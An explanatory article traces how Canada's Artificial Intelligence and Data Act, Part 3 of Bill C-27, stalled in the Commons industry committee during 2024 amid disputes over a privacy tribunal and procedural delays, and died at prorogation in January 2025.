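# How Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act stalled in committee and died in January 2025

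## The bill, the committee and how a bill is reviewed

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the Canadian federal government's first proposed law to regulate artificial intelligence. It formed Part 3 of Bill C-27, a larger bill on privacy and AI that Justin Trudeau's Liberal government tabled in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022. The House approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, whose members began voting on it line by line a year later. When they last took it up, on 26 September 2024, they were still on the privacy provisions near the front and had not reached AIDA. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General, at Trudeau's request, prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and killed every government bill that had not passed, including C-27.

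### Three acts in one bill

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have enacted three laws. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the private-sector privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which dates from 2000. A second act would have created a Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal to impose privacy fines and hear appeals of decisions by the Privacy Commissioner, the independent officer of Parliament who investigates breaches of federal privacy law. According to Charland, Savoie and van den Berg's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (2022), the government first introduced these two privacy acts in 2020 as Bill C-11, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. The third act, AIDA, had not been introduced before.

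The bill's 40 clauses varied greatly in length. Clause 2 contained the entire CPPA, which had 130 sections, and clause 39 contained all of AIDA. A committee working through the clauses in order would have to settle all its disputes over privacy law before it could amend AIDA.

AIDA would have covered private-sector AI systems that crossed provincial or national borders in the course of trade. It exempted federal institutions, the military and the intelligence agencies. Its main duties fell on those who designed, developed or made available a "high-impact" system, a term that the 2022 text left for later regulations to define. They would have had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm and of "biased output", which roughly meant unjustified adverse treatment on a ground prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act. They would also have had to check that the safeguards worked and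 keep records. Those offering or running such a system would have had to publish a plain-language description of it, and the minister would have had to be notified of any use that caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

The bill made a cabinet minister, in practice the minister of innovation, responsible for enforcement. The minister could order a company to hand over records, pay for an audit or stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could delegate these powers, but not the power to make regulations, to a senior official called the Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. Charland and colleagues give the maximum fine for breaching the main duties as $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. For more serious offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that then caused serious harm, the maximum was $25 million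 or 5%, and an individual could go to prison for up to five years less a day.

### From tabling to the end of testimony

At second reading, the House debates a bill's principle. This stage began on 4 November 2022, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, the official record of the bill's progress. Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), written by the law firm Gowling WLG, instead gives 11 April 2022, two months before the bill was introduced. An earlier Gowling WLG chart gives the date as 11/4/22, and somebody evidently read the month as the day.

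The first procedural dispute was over whether AIDA belonged in the bill. The New Democratic Party (NDP) asked the Speaker, Anthony Rota, to let members vote on it separately, and the Conservatives agreed. On 28 November 2022, Rota ruled that the bill's two privacy parts were closely related, but that only a cross-reference for the definition of "personal information" tied AIDA to them (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #136 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*, 2022). He therefore allowed separate votes but did not split the bill. On 24 April 2023, the House adopted the privacy parts by 205 to 109 and AIDA by 203 to 112 (House of Commons, *Journals*, 2023). Liberals, New Democrats, Greens and the Bloc Québécois voted for AIDA, and the Conservatives voted against it (openparliament.ca, *2nd reading of Bill C-27*).

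The committee held its first hearing five months later, on 26 September 2023. The witness was François-Philippe Champagne, the minister of innovation, science and industry, whose department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), had drafted the bill. Champagne told members that the government had heard the criticism and planned a wide range of amendments, but it had no text to show them. Geist (2023), a law professor and regular critic of the government's digital bills, wrote the next day that Champagne "broke the hearings before they had really begun", because dozens of witnesses would now testify about the bill without seeing the planned amendments.

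The committee, where opposition members outnumbered voting Liberals, responded on 28 September 2023 by adopting a motion that required the minister to produce the draft amendments. Champagne sent an overview on 3 October. On 17 October the committee demanded the full wording of the CPPA amendments, which it received three days later, and agreed to wait for the AIDA wording until its hearings turned to AI. The AIDA text arrived on 28 November, with a letter from the minister and a long explanatory guide (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023). By then the committee had held 10 of the 21 meetings that preceded the line-by-line votes.

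The amendments rewrote much of AIDA. They replaced the undefined "high-impact" category with a schedule of seven classes of use, which the cabinet could later add to or cut:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
- decisions about whether an individual gets a service, at what cost and with what priority
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind
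- moderating and ranking content on search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices that other law already covers
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about a party before them
- police work

The amendments would have added duties for general-purpose systems, which are built for many uses, including some their developers had not foreseen. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess its foreseeable harms, test its safeguards, obtain an outside assessment of compliance and make "best efforts" to let the public recognise its output as machine-made. Any AI system that a person might mistake for a human would have had to identify itself. The amendments also split obligations between those who build a system and those who run it, and brought the definition of an AI system closer to that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation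 and Development. In the letter, Champagne called it "pivotal that we pass AIDA now". But the committee could adopt these changes to clause 39 only when it reached that clause, and until then the AIDA before Parliament was still the text of June 2022.

Testimony ended on 14 February 2024. The Parliament of Canada record lists 34 committee meetings on the bill: 21 up to that date, ten in April and May 2024, and three in September. Not all of that time went to the bill. For example, openparliament.ca's transcript of the 11 January 2024 meeting includes a debate about the telecoms company Rogers. Sources disagree on the number of witnesses. Attard-Frost (2025), in *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, counts 137, along with 113 written briefs. Mondaq's total of 69 is best read as a partial count. It is the sum of four categories (officials, scholars, industry and lawyers),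 with no place for unions or civil society groups. Gowling WLG's earlier chart has the same four numbers but gives a total of 93.

### The case against AIDA

The most persistent complaint was that the government had written AIDA without consulting the public. Ana Brandusescu, a McGill University researcher, told the committee on 7 December 2023 that ISED had consulted selectively and largely left out civil society and labour, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #102 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Ryan Turnbull, Champagne's parliamentary secretary, answered that the department had held more than 300 meetings and that two years of consultation on the regulations would follow. Andrew Clement of the University of Toronto reviewed the minister's list of 314 meetings and found 216 with business and nine with civil society, as The Hill Times reported in *AI bill 'democratically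 illegitimate' and litigation 'likely' without proper consultations*. The earliest took place on 23 June 2022, a week after the government tabled the bill, which supported the critics' claim that consultation had not come first. The Assembly of First Nations said that nobody had consulted it before or after the bill was tabled, and warned that a lawsuit was likely.

Critics also objected to the act's scope. In a second-reading speech available on openparliament.ca, the Green member Elizabeth May had pointed out that the definition of a high-impact system was circular, because it meant any system that met the criteria for a high-impact system, and the regulations setting those criteria did not yet exist. The seven classes answered much of this objection. They did less to address the concern of Alexandre Shee, an AI company executive, who told the committee that the act ignored data collection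 and labelling, which Shee estimated at 80% of the work of building AI. Unions and artists' groups found little in the act to protect workers or creators.

Critics also objected that AIDA had no independent regulator. ISED's job is to promote the AI industry, including by seeking investment, and AIDA would have had the same department police it. For that reason, Brandusescu wanted other departments to help redraft the law. In November 2023 the government partly conceded the point with amendments that gave the commissioner powers to investigate and audit that the original text had reserved for the minister. But the commissioner would still have worked inside ISED, and the minister would still have issued the orders to fix a problem. Privacy complaints against companies, by contrast, would have gone to an officer of Parliament.

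Critics also objected to the bundling of AIDA with privacy law, which Rota's ruling had eased for only one vote. Bianca Wylie of the consultancy Digital Public urged members to "wholesale strike AIDA from Bill C-27". Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of the BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, wanted it separated from the bill and started again. The Conservatives had already brought the House a motion to split the bill, which members debated on 30 November 2023 (openparliament.ca, 2023).

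AIDA also had defenders. Yoshua Bengio, the scientific director of the Mila AI institute in Quebec, told the committee on 5 February 2024 that Canada urgently needed such a law and that the bill was "moving in the right direction". Shee also wanted it passed, but with heavier amendments. Redrafting clause 39 could not satisfy both them and Wylie, who wanted it removed.

### How the committee votes on a bill

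After hearing testimony, the committee reviews the bill clause by clause. Members had until 14 March 2024 to submit amendments, and the first clause-by-clause meeting took place on 8 April. The chair calls a clause, then the amendments to it in the order of the lines they would change. Each amendment has a code for the party behind it and a number, such as G-1 for the government's first and CPC-1 for the Conservatives' first. The mover explains the amendment, department officials answer questions, and members debate. Members may also propose a subamendment, a change to the amendment, which the committee must debate and settle before returning to the amendment. The committee votes on the clause only after it has dealt with all the amendments.

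No step in this sequence forces a vote. Standing Order 116, a House rule, exempts committee members from the chamber's limits on how long and how often they may speak. The chair also may not end a debate while a member present still wants to take part, unless the committee or the House has set a time limit. A committee can adopt a limit by majority vote, but members can also debate that motion at length. Speaking at length to prevent a vote is called a filibuster, and a determined minority can keep one going for many meetings.

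Joël Lightbound, the Quebec City Liberal who chaired the committee, could therefore do little to hurry it. A chair can schedule meetings, rule amendments out of order and look for compromises. Lightbound often looked for compromises. In a later dispute over summoning witnesses, he introduced a proposal with "It's up to the committee to decide". On 9 November 2023, with 15 minutes left and a Conservative motion before the committee, he asked for members' consent to send that day's witnesses home. Both exchanges are in openparliament.ca's transcripts.

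Most of the key people in the bill's review spoke at the start of the 8 April meeting, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2024). Members had just unanimously approved a schedule that set aside April and May for the bill when Brad Vis, a Conservative from British Columbia, moved that the committee hold four meetings on Canada's weak productivity. Turnbull, who led for the Liberals, asked whether the aim was delay, and Jean-Denis Garon, the Bloc member, said he was sure it was. Vis said the motion was in good faith, and his Nova Scotia colleague Rick Perkins argued that the committee was "in charge of its own destiny". Brian Masse, the New Democrat, asked whether the Conservatives still opposed the long-form census. The motion failed, 7 to 4, after about a quarter of an hour. Ryan Williams, who had given the Conservatives' first reply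 to Champagne at second reading, was also one of the party's leading voices on the bill.

That 7–4 result matches the party numbers. A chair votes only to break a tie, which left five voting Liberals against six opposition members: four Conservatives, Garon and Masse. The Liberals could win any vote 6 to 5 with the support of either Garon or Masse, while the Conservatives needed both to defeat the government. If one opposition member abstained and the rest voted together against the Liberals, the vote would tie at five and Lightbound, as chair, would decide it. These numbers would be important when the committee considered the proposed privacy tribunal, the first big question on the bill.

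The bill also had several stages left after committee. It would have gone back to the House for report stage, where all members can consider further amendments, and then for third reading, the final vote. The Senate would then have held its own readings and committee study, and the Commons would have had to agree to any Senate amendments before royal assent. Even then, AIDA would not have applied to anyone until the dates the cabinet chose for its provisions to take effect. Most of its detail was left to regulations, on which Turnbull had promised two years of consultation.

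## April and May 2024: the opening clause and the privacy tribunal

From 8 April to 29 May 2024, the committee debated a single clause of Bill C-27 and did not finish it. Under House rules, committees consider a bill's short title (clause 1) and preamble last, so Lightbound began with clause 2, which contained the whole CPPA. Members had proposed 156 amendments to it, ranging from definitions to the rules on fines. AIDA was 37 clauses further on. The government's new schedule of high-impact AI systems was on the last page of Lightbound's 20-page list of amendments.

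### Fifty minutes on a numeral

The first of the 156 amendments, G-1, added the numeral "1" to the word "Schedule" in clause 2's opening words. The schedule is a short table carried over from PIPEDA that lists only one organisation, the World Anti-Doping Agency. Turnbull called G-1 a "very insignificant change" and hoped to get through it quickly. The officials explained that the Department of Justice had recommended the numeral as a drafting convention.

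Perkins suspected another reason. The government's AIDA amendments included a "Schedule 2", the list of seven high-impact uses, and a bill with a Schedule 2 presumably needs a Schedule 1. The officials repeatedly denied any link, because each of the three acts would stand alone once Parliament passed them. But when Rachael Thomas, an Alberta Conservative, pressed the point, Mark Schaan, the most senior ISED official present, agreed that "there is a relationship in the numbering". If G-1 failed, the department would probably remove the number from the AIDA schedule too.

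That concession let Perkins raise the contents of Schedule 2. One of its seven classes covered AI that moderates or ranks content on search engines and social media. Perkins argued that it would let the government influence what Canadians see online, and asked whether any country besides China had given itself such a power. Schaan replied that the schedule set out which kinds of AI system the act would regulate. The dispute concerned the substance of AIDA, which members could not vote on for another 37 clauses. Lightbound asked them to keep to the labelling and said they would get to the substance "if we ever get there".

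Perkins was right about the numbering, but it made no difference to the law. Masse complained instead that nobody from the Department of Justice had come to explain the convention, and that Schaan had no written version of it. "They couldn't be bothered to show up", he said. Williams proposed putting G-1 off until members knew which schedules the bill would have, but Lightbound said that would mean setting aside clause 2 and all 156 amendments. G-1 passed 6 to 5 after about 50 minutes, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's transcript. The committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* show that Garon voted with the Liberals and Masse with the Conservatives.

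The committee spent the rest of the meeting on CPC-1, Vis's proposal to give the CPPA its own preamble recognising the best interests of minors and privacy as a fundamental right. This amendment was more substantive because Schaan confirmed that the bill's existing preamble would not become part of the act. Turnbull supported the idea but not the wording. Schaan had warned that a company required to work out a child's best interests might have to collect more data about the child. The two-hour meeting ended before Turnbull could move an alternative, and the committee had dealt with one amendment.

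### What agreement could do

The pace depended heavily on whether the parties had talked beforehand. On 15 April, members spent most of a meeting on NDP-2, Masse's amendment to the definition of anonymised data, which required that nobody be identifiable from such data. Late in the meeting, Lightbound called a pause so that members could read a Bloc counter-proposal, and the parties used the time to negotiate. "I believe the white smoke has emerged", he said when they came back, according to openparliament.ca. The committee's minutes record no decision on the wording, only unanimous consent to set NDP-2 aside. Members also agreed to a motion by Perkins that followed up his argument over G-1. It ordered ISED to produce the speaking notes for a November 2023 speech in which, according to the motion, its deputy minister had linked Bill C-27 to fighting online misinformation.

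Two days later, the talks produced agreement. Turnbull proposed amending Masse's text to require that anonymised data carry "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" of identifying someone, and the committee accepted the change. It then voted 11 to 0 to correct a French definition. Perkins withdrew a proposed definition of "lawful authority", and members unanimously adopted a longer one from Turnbull. All this took place between 6:23 and 8:18 p.m., the committee's minutes show, after a session with the mining company Rio Tinto. The committee (abbreviated INDU in Parliament) "made haste", according to The Wire Report's *INDU passes several amendments to C-27* (2024).

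On 29 April, members settled three more definitions. They defined a "minor" as anyone under 18, with only the Bloc opposed. They also agreed that "personal information" would include information that a company infers about someone, and that the act would define "profiling". Progress stopped when Vis moved CPC-7, a definition of "sensitive" information.

The label mattered because it raised the level of protection a company had to provide. Vis's text listed ethnic origin, political and religious beliefs, sexual orientation, genetic and biometric data, health, government identifiers, the contents of a person's devices, passwords and financial data. Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, in the Bloc's seat that day, also wanted a test based on context. He first proposed adding any other information "violating the fundamental right to privacy", withdrew that, and then proposed adding information for which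 the context gave a person "a high reasonable expectation of privacy" (committee's minutes, 29 April). The committee spent all of its next meeting, 43 minutes on 1 May, on this second proposal without reaching a vote (committee's minutes, 1 May). When it next returned to the bill, it was still on CPC-7, with a Bloc subamendment under debate (transcript, openparliament.ca).

The parties reached a compromise during a week when the House was not sitting. On 22 May, members adopted a subamendment from Garon that made a high expectation of privacy the general test and dropped the contents of electronic devices from the list. Perkins then changed "includes" to "may include", so that the listed items were examples and did not qualify automatically, and added location data. He also replaced "social security" number with "social insurance" number, the Canadian term. The amended definition passed 11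 to 0.

The committee adopted CPC-8 immediately afterwards, also by 11 to 0, and its minutes for 22 May mention no debate on it. CPC-8 defined a "significant impact" as one "that meets the prescribed criteria", which the cabinet would set later by regulation. Elizabeth May had objected to much the same approach in AIDA's definition of a high-impact system.

### The fight over the tribunal

Williams moved CPC-9 the same evening. Under the bill, the Privacy Commissioner would investigate a complaint, decide whether the company had broken the law and, if necessary, order it to change its practices. But the commissioner could only recommend a fine. The tribunal would decide whether to impose it, and would also hear appeals.

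CPC-9 made 13 changes to the CPPA to remove the tribunal. The commissioner would impose fines directly, after giving the company a chance to respond, and a company that objected could ask a court for judicial review. Part 2 of the bill, which created the tribunal, would then have had little purpose.

The Conservatives objected to the tribunal, which Williams called "just another bureaucratic layer" on 27 May. They wanted the commissioner to have the stronger powers he had asked for, without an intermediary. The officials answered that the commissioner's office began as an ombudsman, which investigates and advises. If it could also fine companies, it would choose its targets, gather the evidence, reach the finding and set the punishment. Samir Chhabra, an ISED director general, described this as "judge, jury and executioner all in one office".

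The officials thought a company could challenge that arrangement for denying it an impartial hearing, and that a court might then make parts of the enforcement system inoperable. That would leave the commissioner with little power to enforce anything, as before the reform. They therefore saw the tribunal as protecting the commissioner's new powers, and Turnbull adopted this as the main Liberal argument.

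The argument supports separating investigators from adjudicators more clearly than it supports creating a tribunal. Alberta's privacy office separates the two internally, and Quebec's regulator has a built-in tribunal function. Chhabra answered that this would be hard to copy in Ottawa because the federal commissioner also enforces the Privacy Act, which covers government institutions, and advises companies and the public, a role that might suffer if the office became more adversarial. That objection is practical and does not show that an internal division would fail in court.

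Both sides also cited foreign practice, often about different things. Vis cited Daniel Therrien, a former Privacy Commissioner, who had told the committee that the tribunal would cause delay and duplicate existing work, and that it had no international precedent. Williams said Canada would be the only G7 country with such a body. Chhabra replied that nearly every comparable country separates investigation from adjudication in some way, and named the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and France. He said Ireland's regulator has to go to another body for a penalty, yet the country has the highest fines under the European Union's data protection law.

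Vis then asked whether many of those countries kept both functions in one institution. Chhabra agreed that some did, but said others, including the UK, used expert tribunals. Because the UK is in the G7, Williams's claim could be true only of the exact Canadian design. However, Chhabra's list did not show that other countries had found a separate tribunal necessary.

The argument about delay was harder to settle because the tribunal did not exist. Williams had repeatedly told members that "justice delayed is justice denied". Chhabra said a privacy case took two years on average just to reach the Federal Court, the first of three possible levels. Runa Angus, another ISED official, said the Social Security Tribunal had heard cases in 43 days in 2021–22. That tribunal rules on benefit claims, so it is a weak guide to how long a fine against a large technology company would take. Chhabra conceded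 that the new tribunal's caseload was very difficult to estimate.

Chhabra also said that without the tribunal, a court would hear each case afresh and give the commissioner's findings no deference. That claim is hard to reconcile with the text of CPC-9, which provided for judicial review. Two days earlier, Angus had described judicial review of the tribunal as a narrow check on whether it had acted reasonably.

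Vis's strongest point was about who would sit on the tribunal. The cabinet would appoint three to six members, and only three needed experience in information and privacy law. On a full tribunal, half the members could be, in Vis's words, "Joe Blow off the street", or someone close to the government. Chhabra said that the selection process was rigorous and that people with a background in software or other areas of law could be useful. Vis objected to the members' connection to the government, but Schaan had already presented the cabinet's role as an advantage because it made appointees accountable through a minister, which officers of Parliament are not.

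Diane McLeod, Alberta's privacy commissioner, had told the committee she was concerned that appeals to the tribunal could interfere with joint federal and provincial investigations. Chhabra and Angus pointed to a section of the CPPA that would let the federal commissioner make agreements with provinces, as the commissioner already did. Chhabra acknowledged that there were several views on the question, and Vis said he would go back to McLeod's office. The committee's transcript for 29 May records these exchanges.

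### The right to sue

By then, members were formally debating a subamendment. The bill would have let individuals sue a company for damages over a privacy violation, but only after the commissioner had found one and any appeal to the tribunal had ended. CPC-9 deleted the references to the tribunal and, with them, the right to sue. On 27 May, Perkins called this "an error on our part" and moved to restore the right. The wording in the committee's minutes kept the opening lines of the section but cut all the conditions after them, so a person could sue without a finding from the commissioner.

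Schaan objected that this right was much broader than the one in the bill. Courts might face large numbers of unfounded cases, and lawyers might advertise for clients and take a share of the damages. A court has no investigators and depends on the evidence the two sides bring, whereas the commissioner can compel a company to hand over information. A judge and the commissioner might also read the same section differently, leaving companies unsure which reading to follow until a higher court ruled. This risk was greater because the CPPA consisted largely of general principles rather than detailed rules.

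Turnbull questioned the officials for about half an hour, and they agreed with most of his suggestions. One was that people who bypassed the commissioner would face higher costs and longer waits. Garon tested that claim by asking whether a Quebecer suing in a provincial court could still wait for the commissioner's report and use it as evidence if the law dropped the conditions. Schaan eventually said yes, so the extra cost would fall only on those who chose not to wait. That answered much of the argument about cost, though the risk of conflicting rulings remained.

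Masse wanted a middle course in which the commissioner would rule first and the courts second, with no tribunal in between. Schaan pointed out that the first condition in the bill already required a finding from the commissioner. Masse could restore that condition and leave out the ones about the tribunal, and he said he would propose this after members dealt with Perkins's version. On 29 May, Williams also said the commissioner should be the first step, although his colleague's subamendment did not require it. The opposition parties were close to an alternative that met the officials' main objection to the new right to sue, but not their objection to the commissioner's power to fine.

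### A vote that did not come

They had to vote on the subamendment before they could get to it. At the end of his questions on 27 May, Turnbull said that it could not go forward and added, "I won't let it." The meeting stopped at 12:55 p.m. for a vote in the House, and the committee's transcript shows no vote on the subamendment or CPC-9.

On 29 May, Masse said he would support removing the tribunal. He had been open to it, he said, but "I haven't been presented a good enough case for it". If Garon also supported removal, the Liberals would lose 6 to 5. Garon had not committed himself, but his questions two days earlier had done little to help the government.

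The next three speakers on the list were the Liberals Turnbull, Tony Van Bynen and Vance Badawey. Turnbull began shortly after 5 p.m. and still had the floor at 5:25. He discussed natural justice, the constitutional risk, joint investigations and the speed of tribunals with the officials, who had already covered much of this. He also said he did not sense the other side "being swayed".

This is good circumstantial evidence that the Liberals preferred delay to a vote they expected to lose. The committee's schedule, adopted on 8 April, supports this too. Members were due to turn to a competition bill on 3 June, so if the debate outlasted May, the tribunal would survive at least until they returned to Bill C-27. Turnbull may also have hoped to win someone over, since Masse had complained of a weak case but had not rejected the idea outright. And delay worked against the government, which wanted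 the whole bill passed, including AIDA.

According to a November 2024 count, the committee had considered 11 amendments: two from the government, eight from the Conservatives and one from the NDP. These figures match the committee's work that spring if they include the definition that Perkins withdrew and exclude CPC-9. None of the 11 was an amendment to AIDA.

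## Other committee business, the autumn pause and prorogation

After 29 May 2024, the committee did almost no more work on the text of Bill C-27. It met on 26 more days that year, going by the dates in openparliament.ca's *Industry, Science and Technology Committee in 2024*, but took up the bill on only three.

Other business had been competing with the bill for the committee's time since Vis's productivity motion on 8 April. The most persistent issue was Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a federal clean-technology fund under investigation for conflicts of interest among its directors. On 27 May, the committee voted 6 to 5 to issue a summons in the SDTC matter.

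In June, members turned to Bill C-352, a competition bill from the NDP leader, Jagmeet Singh, as their April schedule had planned. They last met on the bill on 12 June and reported it to the House a week later, according to the House of Commons list of the committee's work. They did not return to C-27 before the summer. They spent their first meeting of the autumn, on 16 September, on SDTC and its former chair, Annette Verschuren.

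### Three meetings in September

The committee then scheduled C-27 for 19, 23 and 26 September. The meetings lasted about five and a half hours in total, and members discussed the text of the bill for less than five minutes.

A member who has given notice of a motion can move it once they have the floor, even during debate on a bill, and the committee must then deal with the motion first. On 19 September, Lightbound reopened debate on Perkins's subamendment and called on Michelle Rempel Garner, an Alberta Conservative who had just joined the committee. She moved a two-meeting study of Futurpreneur, a non-profit that lends federal money to young entrepreneurs. Her motion cited a news report of $45.9 million in write-offs, and a possible conflict of interest over a loan to the husband of Mélanie Joly, the foreign minister. Turnbull replied that $45.9 million was the value of all Futurpreneur's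 loans, and that the loan to Joly's husband dated from 2013 and had been repaid. Garon said the motion would end up "completely clogging up the committee's agenda". openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #134 for Industry, Science and Technology* records the exchange.

The motion failed after about 40 minutes, and three more followed before the meeting ended. The table lists the motions that occupied the three meetings, leaving out amendments and attempts to adjourn debate.

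| Date | Motion | Mover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Study Futurpreneur | Rempel Garner (Conservative) | Defeated, 7–4 |
| 19 September | Study credit-card rates and fees | Masse (NDP) | Adopted unanimously |
| 19 September | Invite Champagne to discuss his mandate | Perkins (Conservative) | Adopted unanimously |
| 19 September | Study 72 contracts that an ISED employee steered to his own company | Perkins | No vote |
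| 23 September | Set the autumn schedule | Turnbull (Liberal) | Adopted unanimously |
| 23 and 26 September | Obtain ISED's funding agreements with SDTC | Perkins | Adopted, 6–5 |
| 26 September | Study the government's electric-vehicle strategy | Perkins | Defeated, 7–4 |
| 26 September | Rebuke Champagne for his remarks on C-27 | Perkins | Withdrawn |

The Conservatives moved six of the eight motions. They won the SDTC vote with support from both Garon and Masse, but lost when the two sided with the Liberals.

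### The agreed schedule

The idea of a pause came from the opposition. On 19 September, Garon said the committee might need a break from the bill to find solutions, and that Masse's credit-card study could fill the time. Perkins said the government should "come back with some sort of compromise" on the tribunal. Lightbound thought the study would be useful for filling gaps "when we are at a dead end on Bill C-27", according to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology.

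Turnbull turned this into a schedule on 23 September. The committee would consider C-27 that day and on 26 September, then spend two weeks on credit cards and hear from Champagne by 10 October. It would return to the bill on 21 October and study nothing else until it finished clause-by-clause review. Perkins added the words "unless otherwise determined by the committee". Turnbull accepted the addition, though he thought it redundant because a committee can always change its plans.

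When Turnbull introduced the motion, he promised that the Liberals would use the break to "negotiate a path forward on Bill C-27", but the final text in the committee's minutes contains no government promise about the tribunal. Masse supported the motion on the understanding that a "proper plan" would come back. Three days later, he said the committee had passed this unanimously, although the unanimous vote covered only the schedule and not the promise. Turnbull had also considered a clause that would have moved the committee past CPC-9 for the time being. He dropped it because members would have had to set aside all of clause 2, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 135* (2024).

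The committee had scheduled the rest of that afternoon for C-27. When Lightbound called CPC-9, Perkins moved his SDTC motion instead. Masse soon asked whether the two ISED officials, Chhabra and Angus, could leave, since they had also sat through the previous meeting. Lightbound first wanted to keep them until 4:30 p.m. in case the debate ended, but released them about ten minutes earlier. The Liberals did not hurry the debate along either. With minutes left, Turnbull asked for more time to consider Garon's amendment on redacting the documents. Lightbound said he expected the same motion to take up the next meeting.

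### Less than five minutes on CPC-9

He opened the meeting of 26 September by thanking Chhabra and Angus for coming back. He said members had not asked them much lately and that he had "little hope that they will be asked anything" that day (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 136*, 2024).

The committee spent the first 15 minutes on the SDTC motion. Turnbull now accepted Garon's amendment, which removed company names from the documents, but the Liberals still voted against the motion and lost. Lightbound then called CPC-9. Perkins reminded members what it would do and asked whether companies could then appeal directly to court. Before the officials could answer, Masse asked why the committee was debating the tribunal when the government was supposed to be preparing a new position, and suggested suspending the discussion. Perkins agreed but didn't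 want to waste the meeting time, so he moved that the committee hold a four-meeting study of federal subsidies for electric vehicles and batteries.

Chandra Arya, a Liberal, asked whether the officials still needed to be there. Lightbound consulted the opposition and let the officials go shortly before 8:45 a.m., with Perkins's question unanswered.

The electric-vehicle debate lasted more than an hour. Garon complained that the committee was "moving from one motion to the next" and sending officials home when it could be working. Seven of the eleven voting members opposed the motion, and any of them could have moved to adjourn the debate, which forces an immediate vote, but none did. Five of the seven made speeches, three more than once. The Conservative motion displaced the bill, but Masse had already proposed to stop discussing CPC-9, and nobody had objected.

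### Who was filibustering?

The day before, Champagne had told reporters in Montreal that the opposition parties had spent more than a year doing everything possible to slow the bill. Rempel Garner read the remarks to the committee in her own translation from *La Presse*. Perkins responded with a motion in which he blamed Champagne for leaving the bill waiting for a year before second reading. In the motion, he also said Liberal members had filibustered five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings, and he asked for a letter telling them to stop.

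Perkins's count was wrong. A week earlier, he had said the Liberals spent those five meetings "filibustering this amendment", meaning CPC-9. But Williams moved CPC-9 only on 22 May, so it was before the committee at no more than three of the ten meetings that spring. At the first of those, members also settled the definition of sensitive information. The complaint about second reading was exaggerated too. Debate began less than five months after the government tabled the bill, and the vote came after ten months.

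Turnbull denied any filibuster and said that he, like everyone else, had been asking officials for clarity. That is hard to reconcile with his statement in May, "I won't let it," or with the long questioning two days later, which repeated many of the same points. The Liberals did delay a vote on CPC-9, though for fewer meetings than Perkins claimed.

Champagne's accusation described the whole year even less accurately. He treated three parties as one, although the Bloc and the NDP had just helped the Liberals defeat the Futurpreneur motion. In the spring, all parties had voted together for several changes to the bill. For the first two months of the committee's study, members were waiting for Champagne's own amendments to AIDA.

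He had a better case against the Conservatives in September, because Perkins had said openly on the 19th that "we should do other work" until the government sorted out the tribunal. Garon thought the Conservatives expected to be in power soon and had decided to block everything until then. They denied wanting delay for its own sake, and Rempel Garner argued that scrutinising ISED's spending was as much the committee's job as legislation.

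Garon said both sides had filibustered and that the deadlock was "everybody's fault and nobody's fault at the same time". Kris Klein, a Canadian privacy lawyer, also blamed no single party. Masse at first criticized both large parties. He called the electric-vehicle motion a "hit-and-run attempt" on certain projects, but also said the government side had been delaying. By November, after two months without a new position on the tribunal, he was saying that the Liberals had filibustered their own bill and that the situation was "entirely their fault".

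Garon said that all three opposition parties opposed the tribunal, and that the minister or the department had been so rigid that Turnbull's task was almost impossible. The opposition therefore had six votes to remove the tribunal, but the Liberals could keep talking for as long as they liked, so those votes were of little use without an agreement.

Lightbound took no side, in keeping with his remark to members a week earlier that "I just channel the will of the committee". He let Perkins move the motion about Champagne without notice because the committee was technically still on C-27. Turnbull tried to adjourn the debate and lost 6 to 5. Garon then proposed replacing the motion with a letter from the clerk urging Champagne to be more careful in public. Lightbound said the letter would be more appropriate coming from him as chair. The Liberals agreed when he asked them, and Perkins withdrew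 the motion. The committee's minutes record that the letter would refer to the *La Presse* article. The meeting, the last on Bill C-27, ended at 10:03 a.m.

### Attempts to split the bill

Separating AIDA from the privacy acts would have allowed Parliament to pass those acts, once members agreed on them, without first working through AIDA. It would not have settled the tribunal dispute, because the tribunal was part of the privacy legislation.

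The Speaker's ruling of November 2022 had given members separate votes at second reading but left the bill whole. The Conservatives' motion a year later did not divide it either. By September 2024, the other opposition parties also supported splitting the bill. Garon said the Bloc had always wanted to do this and pass it in parts. Masse proposed resolving the tribunal issue, sending the privacy part to the Senate and deciding on AI afterwards.

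Masse's main reason was time. On 26 September, he said he doubted that the committee could "legitimately get to the AI stuff". He thought the Senate would probably need too long even if Parliament ran its full term, but that agreed privacy measures would be useful to whoever governed next. Turnbull still spoke of passing both privacy and AI legislation.

In November, Masse told the committee that he had a proposal ready to split the bill in the House. He brought his motion on 10 December, but C-27 was still a single bill when the session ended less than a month later.

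### How the pause continued

The committee met on 21 October, the date set for its return to C-27, but did not take up the bill. Its credit-card study was still under way on 7 November, and the House then ordered the committee to examine possible anti-competitive behaviour in electronic money transfers, with a deadline of 17 December. Lightbound added double meetings on two Mondays to get through the work.

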